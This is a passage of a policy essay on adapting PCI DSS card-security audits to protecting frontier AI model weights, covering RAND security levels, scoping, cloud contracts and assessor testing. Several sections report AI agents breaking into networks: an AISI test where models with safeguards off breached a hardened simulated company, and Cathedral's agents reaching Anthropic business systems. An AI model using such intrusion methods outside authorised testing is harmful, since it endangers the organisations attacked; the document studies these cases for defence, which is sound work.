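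Now suppose the target is a model that cost $300 million to train, and a rival government would pay $30 million for a copy. Raising the cost of a break-in from $20,000 to $60,000 would not deter that government, and neither would raising it to $5 million. The government can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

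Even these prices probably overstate what an attack would cost a state. RAND points out that a state already has hackers, tools and infrastructure, so one more operation costs it much less than building the capability from nothing.

Also, a checklist can cover only the attack methods its writers know about. Thieves mostly use known methods, so a checklist that blocks those stops most of what they can do. But a state can pay someone to find a new method, such as an exploit for a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor has not yet discovered. RAND assumes that some methods remain unknown to security experts. Checklist writers also cannot learn from attacks that stay secret, and many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public.

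### RAND's attacker classes

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and each class can do everything that the class below it can. RAND bases its security levels on these classes, so a system at SL3 should be able to stop an OC3 attacker.

RAND's OC1 category covers hobbyists and more skilled hackers who attack indiscriminately. OC2 covers professionals working alone and capable groups making a limited effort. OC3 covers well-known criminal gangs, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND groups them because stopping any of them takes a similar investment, though not the same measures. OC4 includes many intelligence agencies, and the leading states can run operations of this kind more than a hundred times a year. Even the most capable states rarely mount OC5 operations. Card thieves would mostly belong in OC2, with the best-organised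 gangs in OC3.

To work out what each class of attacker could do, RAND listed 38 ways to gain access to weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. Experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation using it was to succeed, usually against an average technology company with SL1 defences. Eight methods scored 1 for the three lower classes but higher for OC4 or OC5. RAND then generally placed each countermeasure in the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it counters, and adjusted the result with the experts.

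The experts agreed much more about the lower three classes than about OC4 and OC5. This is a problem for checklist writers, who need agreement on what the attacker can do before they decide which controls to require.

### How high a checklist can reach

As a first guess, a card-style checklist could certify a developer up to about SL3, but not at SL4 or SL5. The table compares what each level requires with what an assessor could establish from documents, interviews and inspection. The last column is an inference, because RAND did not design its levels for card assessors.

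| Level | Some of what the level demands | What a card-style assessor could establish |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates, basic staff training | Nearly all of it |
| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, logs of every sensitive interaction, outside security reviews | Nearly all of it |
| SL3 | Very few people with access, approval by several people, interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of security, an elite team hired to attack the system | Whether the measures exist, but often not whether they are good enough |
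| SL4 | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output, audited source code for hardware, no personal devices nearby | Whether the measures exist, but not whether they would stop a state |
| SL5 | Weight enclaves and the other measures in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues | The same as SL4, with less public evidence about the attacker |

A checklist suits SL2 very well. RAND describes SL2 as the fundamentals and current best practice, applied everywhere without blind spots, and an assessor with a long list is good at finding blind spots. PCI DSS already has counterparts for most of SL2's items, including key management, visitor logs and staff training.

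Assessors start to need judgement at SL3. One item is easy to audit because it tells the developer to implement NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent, and that publication is a list of controls. But RAND also calls for "effective" honeypots (decoys that reveal an intruder) and security staff with concrete experience of the kind of persistent attacker that states employ. Its main advice at this level is to shrink the attack surface, meaning every route an intruder could try. An assessor can count the people and programs with access to the weights, but it isn't obvious what number should count as a pass.

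A checklist could certify SL2 by itself, but it could certify SL3 only if one of its items were a demanding test by people whose skill the assessor could vouch for.

Above SL3, some measures become easier to check. An engineer can measure whether a piece of hardware limits the data leaving a room much more easily than they can judge whether a honeypot is convincing. A draft SL5 standard also exists, which shows that the requirements can be written down. It is harder to show that the measures would stop a state than to show that a developer has them. RAND offers its benchmarks as estimated minimum requirements and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer could therefore have every item on the SL4 list and still not be at SL4, and a certificate labelled "SL4" would mislead most readers.

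Mitch and colleagues also see a limit to what industry-led certification can achieve, but for a different reason. They rate the security it would achieve "medium-low" because the organisers might weaken the standard to attract members. They give a "high" rating only to rules that a government enforces, with government testers independently trying to break in. The industry scheme would rely on vulnerability scans and periodic outside audits. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, but they suggest that a card-style regime would face pressure to stay at the lower levels even if its organisers knew how to write a stricter checklist.

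### Where developers stand now

Developers seldom say which level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said this information was "not publicly stated anywhere" and offered a personal estimate instead.

Developers' public documents describe individual measures and plans. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, identifies two measures in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that come close to SL4. Anthropic lets only approved programs run on certain systems, and it limits outgoing bandwidth through the network, whereas RAND's benchmark calls for doing so through hardware. The essay also cites Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap as evidence of a gap between the company's current security and where it wants to be in roughly a year.

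OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as the essay quotes it, requires extra security during development for any model that has reached "Critical" capability or that the company forecasts will reach it, whether or not OpenAI releases the model. The essay found the details of the extra security vague or missing. This matters more now than when the essay came out. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity in its system card of 17 November. An auditor would want to see which controls OpenAI added in response, and when.

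The essay estimates that frontier companies are broadly at SL3. It gives no item-by-item assessment, and some of the incidents it lists suggest a lower level. In March 2026 a misconfigured content system at Anthropic revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, before the company intended. Later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. In April, on the day the company began a limited release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach the model.

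None of these incidents was a theft of weights. Still, supplier reviews and configuration monitoring belong to SL2, and SL3 requires everything in SL2. The speaker in *Security* also said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, which SL2 forbids. It seems safest to treat SL3 as the optimistic end of the range. This uncertainty is an argument for an ordinary checklist audit, since nobody outside the companies can currently confirm that they meet even basic requirements.

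### Insiders

PCI DSS does contain rules about employees. A company must screen people, within the limits of local law, before hiring them into jobs with access to the cardholder data environment. For cashiers who see one card at a time, screening is only recommended. The company must also review everyone's access rights at least every six months. If staff handle readable encryption keys by hand, no one person may control a whole key. Shops must inspect their card terminals for tampering, since a dishonest employee or a visitor could attach a device that copies cards.

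These rules fit a clerk or administrator who might sell card numbers. Model weights need more protection, because one engineer with the right access could copy the entire model at once. Screening before hiring does little to stop an employee whom a foreign agency bribes or threatens years later. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribing employees, threatening them, and placing a candidate in a job at the company.

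RAND's SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer could therefore pass an SL2 audit with no serious protection against its own staff. SL3 adds an insider threat programme, approval by several people for sensitive operations, and testers who act as malicious employees. Giving fewer people access may be the most useful measure.

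An audit of weight security would also miss some of what an insider can steal. For example, an employee could hide a recording device in a room where managers discuss research. The recording would be more likely to capture plans and techniques than weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe such secrets as hard to isolate. SL3 includes regular sweeps for unauthorised devices, but as part of the physical security of the weights, so a developer could sweep its data centre thoroughly without checking the meeting room.

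A frontier model can also act as an agent inside its developer's network, and so become an insider itself, which card data cannot do.

### Attack by AI

The argument so far assumes that finding a new way into a well-defended network takes a lot of money. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published evidence that this is becoming less true. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network AISI had built. In April, AISI had reported the first model to complete a much easier test, a small, weakly defended network with a way in that AISI had built deliberately. Zero Energy had stronger defences and no such route.

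The simulated company does sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), each model started on a computer with network access but no login, and had to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems. AISI gave it nothing but that goal.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
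| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and that it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, between 10 and 13 November. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to alarms. A Windows feature that guards stored credentials was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. A router error also let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so in effect they began with a foothold.

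The lack of internet access and human help also held the models back, and Zorz reports that bigger budgets or better supporting software might have improved the results. According to Thesis9, AISI wants people to read the test as "a floor, not a ceiling".

AISI did not grade Zero Energy against PCI DSS or RAND's levels, so how it would have rated on either is unknown. A good card assessor might well have caught the router error. But the designers had worked from a threat model and experts had reviewed the security design, which is more than many certified merchants have done. The models got through by forming hypotheses about the defences, running experiments and building their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

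In the invented shop example, the standard worked by raising the thief's costs from $20,000 to $60,000. A thief who could get most of the skilled work done for a few hundred dollars would find many more shops worth robbing. The $168 covers only the use of the model, and a real thief would also have to avoid detection and get the data out. Even so, at that price the thief could afford many failed attempts.

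There are still limits to what these models can break. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in tests against real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

### What this does to a slow standard

RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they can stop, so a developer could keep every control working and still drop a level because attackers had improved. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, predicts in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI will give less-resourced attackers more and more power. If a criminal gang can rent something close to the hacking skill of an intelligence agency, then stopping OC3 attackers will take some of the measures that RAND reserved for SL4, but not all of them, since a language model does not make an armed break-in much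 cheaper.

Patching shows how a fixed rule goes out of date. PCI DSS gives companies one month from release to install a patch for a critical vulnerability. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from discovering a vulnerability to confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A one-month deadline was comfortable in 2022, but a company that takes the full month now is exposed for most of it, and an assessor would still have to pass the company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now wants organisations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

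The volume of patches has grown too. The head of the NCSC said in a speech that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Many companies may therefore be unable to meet a rule requiring patches "within hours". Frontier developers have a better chance because they have the engineers and the models to automate the work.

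A standard for weights could handle this by keeping such numbers in an annex reviewed every few months. Certificates could also date the threat as well as the assessment. One might state, for example, that the controls matched what criminal groups could do as of December 2026. If a new model then did to a harder network what GPT-6.2 Astra did to Zero Energy, the body in charge could recall the certificates early instead of waiting for the annual assessment. The card regime needs this less because its attackers have usually changed slowly enough for the Council to keep up.

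### Most intrusions still exploit basic failures

Defenders of the checklist can fairly reply that most attackers, with or without AI, still get in through holes that a checklist would have closed. The NCSC made this point in November 2026, a week before AISI published its test. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. The attackers were adapting software that security professionals use to test their clients, and combining it with cheap models.

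None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the agency believed that standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools worked faster than people and searched more thoroughly, but they were noisy and easy to detect. The NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier.

AI developers' own accidents fit the pattern. During security tests in the summer of 2026, AI models built by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into real systems, mostly by simple methods such as logging in with exposed credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

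If anything, AI makes minimum security requirements more valuable. Attackers using AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years, so a company can no longer count on being overlooked. A developer that skips the basics also wastes much of what it spends on advanced defences, since a state that finds an exposed password will use it and save its zero-days for later.

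But the NCSC's evidence is about attacks that organisations across the economy notice and report. These will mostly be easily detected attacks by ordinary criminals, and the covert operations that RAND's experts described will hardly appear among them. A single successful intrusion can also matter more to a frontier developer than to a retailer. If 99 of every 100 intrusions used basic methods and a checklist stopped all 99, a retailer would avoid nearly all of its losses, but a developer could still lose its weights to the hundredth.

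For a developer, passing the checklist therefore makes more sense as a prerequisite for a harder assessment than as the result outsiders rely on. It would save an expensive team of testers from spending its first week finding missing updates and shared passwords. The certificate should also name the class of attacker the assessment covered, because a customer or government that saw only "compliant" might assume that states were included.

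## Which systems an assessment covers

The card rules on encryption, access and logging apply only to systems that are in scope, so a company can make its assessment cheaper by leaving systems out. It can also leave them out by mistake. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO Discusses Scoping and Segmentation Guidance*, chief technology officer Troy Leach said that investigators kept finding companies that had not known their breached systems held card data.

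### How a merchant draws the boundary

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) advises companies to assume that everything is in scope until they verify otherwise. A hypothetical hotel with 300 computers illustrates the steps.

The hotel first lists every way it receives card numbers, and traces each number until the hotel destroys it or passes it on. Numbers arrive at the front desk, through the website and by phone. If it searches carefully, the hotel may also find them in recordings of phone calls, or in an old spreadsheet in the events office. The systems and staff that handle these numbers make up the cardholder data environment. The environment also includes any computer on the same network segment, even one that never handles a card number.

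Next, the hotel adds every system that can connect to that environment, directly or through another machine, and every system that could affect its security. These include the server that checks staff passwords, the one that distributes software updates, and the laptop an administrator uses to manage the booking database. None of them holds card numbers, but an attacker who controlled the password server could log in to the booking database as anyone.

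The hotel can then use network segmentation, such as firewalls or physically separate networks, to cut off systems that don't need to reach card data. The Council strongly recommends segmentation but does not require it. Without it, one computer with a card number on it brings all 300 into scope. To leave a computer out of scope, the hotel must ensure that even an attacker with full administrative control of it could not affect the security of the card data. The office computers may use the same password server as the booking database, as long as nobody can get through that server to the database.

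The hotel is responsible for getting the boundary right, and the assessor for checking it. Under Requirement 12.5.2, the hotel must document and confirm its scope at least every twelve months and after any significant change. Companies must look for card data in backups and outside the environment they have already defined, according to the text of the requirement on the compliance site Securitm. Service providers must confirm their scope every six months, according to WithPCI's *12.5.2.1 Additional requirement for service providers only*. Appendix A3 of the standard, also on WithPCI, shortens the interval to three months for companies that a card brand or acquirer singles out for extra checks. A penetration tester must also try to get past the segmentation at least once a year.

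Many companies used to neglect scope validation because, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, assessors before version 4 did not have to mark it "in place" or "not in place" the way they marked ordinary requirements. A standard for weights should therefore make the inventory of copies a requirement that a developer can fail.

### Shrinking the scope

The hotel can shrink its scope much further by not holding card numbers. With point-to-point encryption, the card terminal encrypts the number as the guest taps, and only the payment provider has the key. The hotel's tills and network handle data that nobody at the hotel can decrypt. For later charges, such as the minibar, the provider gives the hotel a token to use in place of the card number, which is of little use to a thief. Segmentation might leave 40 of the 300 computers in scope, while encryption and tokens might leave only the terminals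 and a few machines that manage them.

The Council warns that no technology removes every requirement. The hotel still has to guard its terminals against tampering and keep track of its provider. Even so, the scoping rules save a merchant money if it stops holding card numbers, whereas most rules in PCI DSS make it spend money guarding them. This may be the most useful effect of the whole regime, because a hotel that holds no card numbers cannot leak them, even if it misses many of its software updates.

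The card numbers are still stored at payment providers, though, and a thief who breaks into one gets far more of them than any hotel held. Moving the numbers there is worthwhile only if the providers are much better defended.

Attackers can also exploit the boundary by breaking into a system that the company has declared out of scope and moving from there through other systems to the card data, a pattern the Council describes as common. The thieves who stole card data from the retailer Target in 2013, for example, started with a refrigeration contractor's credentials. The Council therefore recommends patching and monitoring out-of-scope systems, although PCI DSS does not require it.

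### Where the weights are

To apply these steps to weights, an auditor needs a rule for what counts as a copy. PCI DSS depends on the card number, which has a fixed form, but weights have no fixed form because developers constantly turn one version of a model into another. A workable rule might count any file that a thief could use, alone or with publicly available material, to recover most of the model's capability.

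A version compressed to 4 bits per weight would count under this rule, and so would a fine-tuned version, which has been trained further for a task such as coding. An adapter, a small file of changes that works only when combined with the full model, would not count as long as the full model stayed secret. A small model trained to imitate the large one would need its own assessment, because it might be harmless or nearly as capable as the large one.

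The table follows one model through its life. It is a general picture, since developers differ in what they own and what they rent.

| Place | What is there | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | The current weights, spread over thousands of accelerators | The developer, often on machines that a cloud company owns |
| Checkpoint storage and backups | Saved copies from throughout the training run | The developer's infrastructure staff, often on rented storage |
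| Research copies | Full copies for experiments and safety tests | Individual research teams |
| Fine-tuned versions | Full copies with further training, or adapters | Product and research teams |
| Compressed versions | Smaller copies that are cheaper to run | The engineers who prepare models for customers |
| Inference servers | Copies in memory, answering requests | The developer, with whoever owns the data centre |
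| Partner clouds | Copies that a cloud company offers to its own customers | Largely the cloud company |

There can be many copies of a model's weights. A developer that trains for 100 days and saves a checkpoint every six hours makes 400 copies. If it later serves the model on 10,000 accelerators, and each copy needs 16, there are 625 more copies in memory at any moment.

Many systems that never hold weights would also be in scope. The scheduler that assigns jobs to accelerators can start a program that reads the weights, and whoever controls the code-signing service can approve such a program. The company's login service and update servers would be in scope for the same reason as the hotel's. So would a coding agent, an AI model that writes and edits software, if it can change the code that handles the weights. If a developer uses such agents in all its engineering work, much of the company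 could be in scope unless it keeps that code separate from the rest.

An assessor could check the inventory by searching for copies of the weights in places where the developer says there are none. Weight files are large, so this search should be easier than one for card numbers. Confirming the inventory annually would be too infrequent for a company that trains and releases several models a year. The three-month interval in Appendix A3 seems about right, with an extra check whenever a model goes to a new site or a new partner.

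### What a developer can leave out

If the developer deletes old checkpoints, keeping only the latest three and one for each week of training, it has about 17 instead of 400. But this does not remove any systems from the assessment if all the checkpoints were on the same storage. Deleting research copies may remove more systems, because each copy can bring its own storage, users and everything connected to them into the assessment.

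A hardened inference interface can replace many of the research copies of the weights. Researchers send prompts to a central server and get answers back, but cannot read the weights file. It is less clear whether their laptops then leave the scope. Under the Council's guidance, an administrator's laptop that reaches card data through an intermediate computer stays fully in scope. But the public internet is out of scope, though companies must defend their systems against it. A developer could treat its office network the same way, as untrusted, and let its users do no more than a customer can.

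That would work for researchers who only need the model's answers. Those who study a model's internal workings have to read values inside it, so their tools would stay in scope.

Confidential computing is the nearest equivalent to point-to-point encryption. If nobody could read the weights outside the accelerator and only the developer could release the keys, the host computers, the network and the cloud company's administrators would handle only encrypted data. Most of them could then drop out of scope, much as the hotel's tills do. Today's chips do not isolate the weights well enough, so for now they all remain in scope.

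The accelerators that train the model and those that serve customers will stay in scope whatever the developer does, since both need the weights in usable form. The key store, the code-signing service and the people who can approve an export will also stay in scope.

### When a cloud company runs the machines

According to the PCI Security Standards Council, a merchant that outsources its payments is still responsible for making sure the provider protects the data. Under Requirement 12.8, the merchant must keep a list of its service providers, sign a written agreement with each, and check at least once a year that each complies with PCI DSS. The merchant must also record which requirements it meets, which the provider meets, and which they share. These duties also cover providers that never handle card data but could affect its security.

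The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures* (2024) includes a sample matrix for dividing up the work. A matrix for weights on rented machines might look like this.

| Task | Developer | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the building and the machines | Reviews the evidence | Does the work |
| Update firmware and host software | Decides which versions are acceptable | Installs them and reports changes |
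| Manage encryption keys | Does the work | Has no access |
| Decide which programs may read weights | Does the work | Blocks everything else |
| Erase or destroy failed drives | Checks the records | Does the work |
| Investigate an alarm | Leads | Hands over logs by an agreed deadline |

Each side might leave a task like erasing failed drives to the other. Filling in the matrix makes them decide who will do it before a drive containing a checkpoint is thrown away.

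A cloud company could show one attestation to all its AI customers, as card service providers do with merchants. Developers that rent space in the same data centre would then not each have to audit it.

Partner clouds are harder to assess. When a cloud company sells a model to its own customers, it may run the accounts that hold the weights, and the developer may see little of what happens in them. The cloud company can also be a competitor. Google rents computing power to Anthropic and trains models that compete with Claude. The developer's auditor has a right to inspect the cloud company only if a contract grants it. If a standard for model weights followed the payment-card precedent, the developer would have to obtain that right, or an acceptable independent assessment of the cloud company, before handing over the weights. Otherwise the developer would fail that requirement, however good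 its own security was.

### The contractor's access to Mythos Preview

Two incidents at Anthropic in 2026 show how much it matters which systems an assessment covers. Neither is known to have led to a theft of weights.

Anthropic announced the limited release of Mythos Preview on 7 April. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), summarising Bloomberg's reporting in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, writes that a handful of people in a private Discord chat got into the model that day. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group then guessed where the model was, using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from the AI training startup Mercor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes this as guessing a web address from the pattern of other models' addresses.

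The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It said it was acting out of curiosity, and it had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. It still had access when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, the company also said it had found no evidence of activity beyond its vendors or of any effect on its own systems.

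These accounts are compatible, because the group could use the model without controlling any computer that Anthropic regards as its own. Neither side mentioned a copy of the weights. An audit limited to places where weights exist would have left out the contractor's environment, assuming it held no copy. The card rules on connected systems are a reason to include it, because it could send requests to servers that did hold the weights. An assessor who included it could have tried a contractor's login on models that the contractor had no reason to use. This quick test might well have exposed the problem.

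For a restricted model, the wider boundary makes more sense. Like a thief with the weights, this group could use a model it should not have had, although Anthropic could still cut off its access. But the boundary cannot include everyone with a login. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access, and an auditor could not assess all those companies. It would be more practical to examine how the developer grants and withdraws access, and whether it would notice the wrong people using an account.

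### Cathedral and the business systems

The October incident began when Cathedral, a startup, tested Anthropic's security with AI agents under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents found a way in within 12 hours. They went through third-party software for administration, sales, HR and IT, and reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

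Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said Cathedral had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Cathedral's figure of 12 hours could be consistent with this account if it covers only the successful attempt.

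The two companies disagreed about what the test meant, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on The Washington Post's reporting. Cathedral's draft report described a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most vulnerable technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation. He considered the problem significant and common to many companies, but thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

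A card-style assessment might have left out all these business systems. That would have been correct only if an attacker with full control of them could not have used them to get closer to the weights. The incident doesn't show whether this was possible, because Anthropic's statement covers only what Cathedral reached, and Cathedral says it held back. The IT systems deserve the most suspicion because IT tools often reset passwords and manage laptops, and a tool that did so for people with access to weights would be in scope under the Council's categories. Slack would also be in scope if engineers used it to share credentials or approve exports. Neither company has named the software involved, so outsiders cannot tell whether these systems belonged in scope.

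The salary and job-offer records offer no technical route to the weights, so the card rules would probably exclude them. But a foreign agency could use them to pick out an employee to bribe or recruit. Bringing the whole HR department into scope would be excessive, but a narrower rule could cover any record that shows which employees have access to weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

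People can also copy much of a model's behaviour without breaking into anything. In a method called distillation, they send many questions through the public interface, collect the answers and train another model on them. The resulting model has its own weights, and may be less capable than the original but much cheaper to produce.

There are good reasons to leave distillation out of a weight audit. Someone copying a model this way uses the interface as any customer might, and no single request has to look suspicious. The main defences are checks on who opens an account, limits on use and searches for unusual patterns of questions, and it is hard to set a pass mark for any of these. The controls that protect the weight file do little against distillation. For example, a half-megabit connection would take about a year to transfer the weights of a 2-terabyte model, but under 18 hours to transfer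 a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, which come to 4 gigabytes at four bytes a token.

The card industry divides its work in a similar way. PCI DSS protects card data, and banks and card brands use other rules and systems to detect fraudulent purchases.

On the other hand, a developer loses some of the same advantage when a competitor imitates its model as when a thief steals its weights, and the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines already call for testing whether outsiders can extract a model. An interface can also reveal some of the weights themselves. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered a complete layer of each of two older OpenAI models for under $20, using numerical details the interface returned with its answers.

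A weight audit should test whether the interface reveals any of the model's actual weights, because that would leak the protected data. Imitation of the model's behaviour probably fits better in a separate assessment of how the developer checks and monitors its customers. For a restricted model such as Mythos Preview, an auditor would have to do much of the work for that second assessment anyway to find out who can use the model.

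## What the assessor tests, and how much access that takes

After confirming the scope, a card assessor tests each applicable requirement. The methods are ordinary, and most of them would work on a store of model weights. They would also give the assessor a lot of information that would be useful to a thief.

### How a card assessor gathers evidence

The PCI Security Standards Council often has assessors test a single requirement in more than one way, such as by reading documents and interviewing staff. *PCI compliance assessment processes*, a guide from the security firm SecureTrust, uses firewall changes as an example. Suppose a supermarket chain's policy requires a manager to approve every change. The assessor reads the policy, asks the network engineers how they get approval, inspects the settings on some of the firewalls, and looks up the records of some recent changes. The results should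 agree. If a firewall lets in traffic that no record explains, either somebody changed it without approval or the records are incomplete. Interviews alone would probably miss this, because people tend to describe how a process is supposed to work.

For some requirements, the assessor relies on tests that other people ran, such as the quarterly software scans for known weaknesses and the yearly penetration test. One of the merchant's own employees may do the penetration test if they are qualified and independent of the team that runs the systems. The assessor checks that the tests covered the right systems and that the merchant fixed the problems and tested again. An assessor can do all this properly and still reach the wrong conclusion if the scanner missed a weakness.

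The assessor then writes the Report on Compliance. *The New Approach To Reporting*, a set of slides by Cumberland and Holloway, two of the Council's directors, lists four kinds of evidence that the report must identify: documents, interviews, observations and data from the systems. The slides also distinguish "not applicable", which means the assessor has confirmed that a requirement doesn't apply, from "not tested", which means nobody checked. An audit of weights would need the same distinction. A developer might have good reasons for leaving a partner's cloud out of this year's assessment, but readers should be able to see that it did.

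### Scanners that passed a faulty shop

*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) describes a test of how much the scans could miss. The researchers built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws and ordered scans from six commercial services. A remote scanner could in principle find 29 of the flaws. It could not check the other six from outside, because they concerned how the shop stored and displayed data, such as keeping card verification codes in its database.

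Each service first scanned the shop with every flaw in place. The researchers then fixed only what the service told them to fix, and had it scan again until the shop passed. All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws.

| Scanner | Approved by the Council | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
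| 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because they used the same scanning system, at very different prices.

All six services noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, but only two insisted on a fix, even though the Council's guidelines for scanning vendors call for an automatic failure in that case. None of the services reported that the shop let customers send their login details unencrypted, and none found either of two SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker send commands to the database through a login form. The paper's main text says that five of the six services did not follow the guidelines, while the abstract says that none fully did.

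The researchers then wrote a scanner that ran 17 of the checks without disturbing a site, and used it on 1,203 real sites that took card payments. On 1,031 of them (86%), it found at least one flaw that should have stopped the site from passing. A comparison on 100 of the sites found only one false alarm. The most common disqualifying flaw, on 63% of sites, was loading a script from elsewhere without checking whether it had been altered. The researchers assumed that most of these shops had passed their scans, since banks require it, but could not confirm this. They suggested that some banks might not be reading the scan reports closely.

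These results describe the scanning market of 2019. Version 4 of PCI DSS has since added rules on scripts in payment pages, and the Council told the researchers that it keeps changing its tests of scanning vendors so that vendors can't learn the answers. The experiment left out on-site assessors, who may be more thorough. Still, the approved services certified a shop that should have failed, even though each had passed a test that the Council supervised. A weight auditor should therefore treat a clean scan as weak evidence.

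The method is worth copying. Whoever supervises weight auditors could build an imitation weight store, hide a few accounts with unauthorised read access in it, and see which auditors find them.

### An assessment of one weight store

A hypothetical example shows how assessors might apply the card methods to weights. A developer keeps a 2-terabyte model in one store. Its policy requires written approval, renewed every six months, for every person and program that can read the weights.

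**Listing the readers.** The store's permission list names a dozen people and three groups. The assessor expands the groups, including any groups inside them, and adds the programs with their own access. This gives 58 people and 21 programs. Another eight administrators have no permission to read the weights but could grant it to themselves, so the total is 87. The assessor runs this search, or watches an engineer run it, because a list the developer prepared in advance might leave someone out.

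The assessor compares the list of 87 readers with the approvals and finds that 73 have a current one. The other 14 are six engineers who have moved to different teams, five programs from finished experiments, and three administrators whom nobody had thought of as readers. Because approvals can also be mistaken, the assessor picks some of the 73 and asks the managers who approved them why those readers need to read the weights rather than query the model through a protected interface.

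The assessor compares each access record from the last 90 days with the approvals in force when the access occurred. Every read should have an approved reader, a reason such as a training job, and a destination inside the approved systems. Suppose 40,000 reads pass and 11 fail. Nine of the failures came from a backup program whose approval had lapsed for a week. The other two were copies made to a research machine by an engineer who was allowed to use the weights but not to copy them, and nobody followed up on the alert they triggered.

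The logs may also be incomplete. To check, the assessor opens a harmless file in the store at a noted time and looks for the entry in the log. The assessor can also compare the store's count of bytes sent with the network's count, since a large gap would mean that some reads never reached the log.

The assessor tests whether anyone can make an unapproved copy of the weights. To avoid risking the real ones, the developer puts a dummy file in the store with the same size, format and protection as a real checkpoint, but filled with random numbers. Someone without approval tries to open it, an approved engineer tries to send it to a laptop, and a single approver tries to export it without the required second signature. The assessor records whether each attempt worked, whether it raised an alarm, and how long the security team took to respond. Suppose the system blocks everyone except the engineer,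 who moves 30 gigabytes before the team steps in. That is 1.5% of the file, but a patient thief might take smaller pieces and never set off the alarm.

| Step | What the assessor has to see | What would be a failure |
|---|---|---|
| List the readers | Permissions, group memberships, administrators' powers | A reader the developer did not know about |
| Compare with approvals | Approval records, staff lists, interviews with managers | A reader with no current approval or no good reason |
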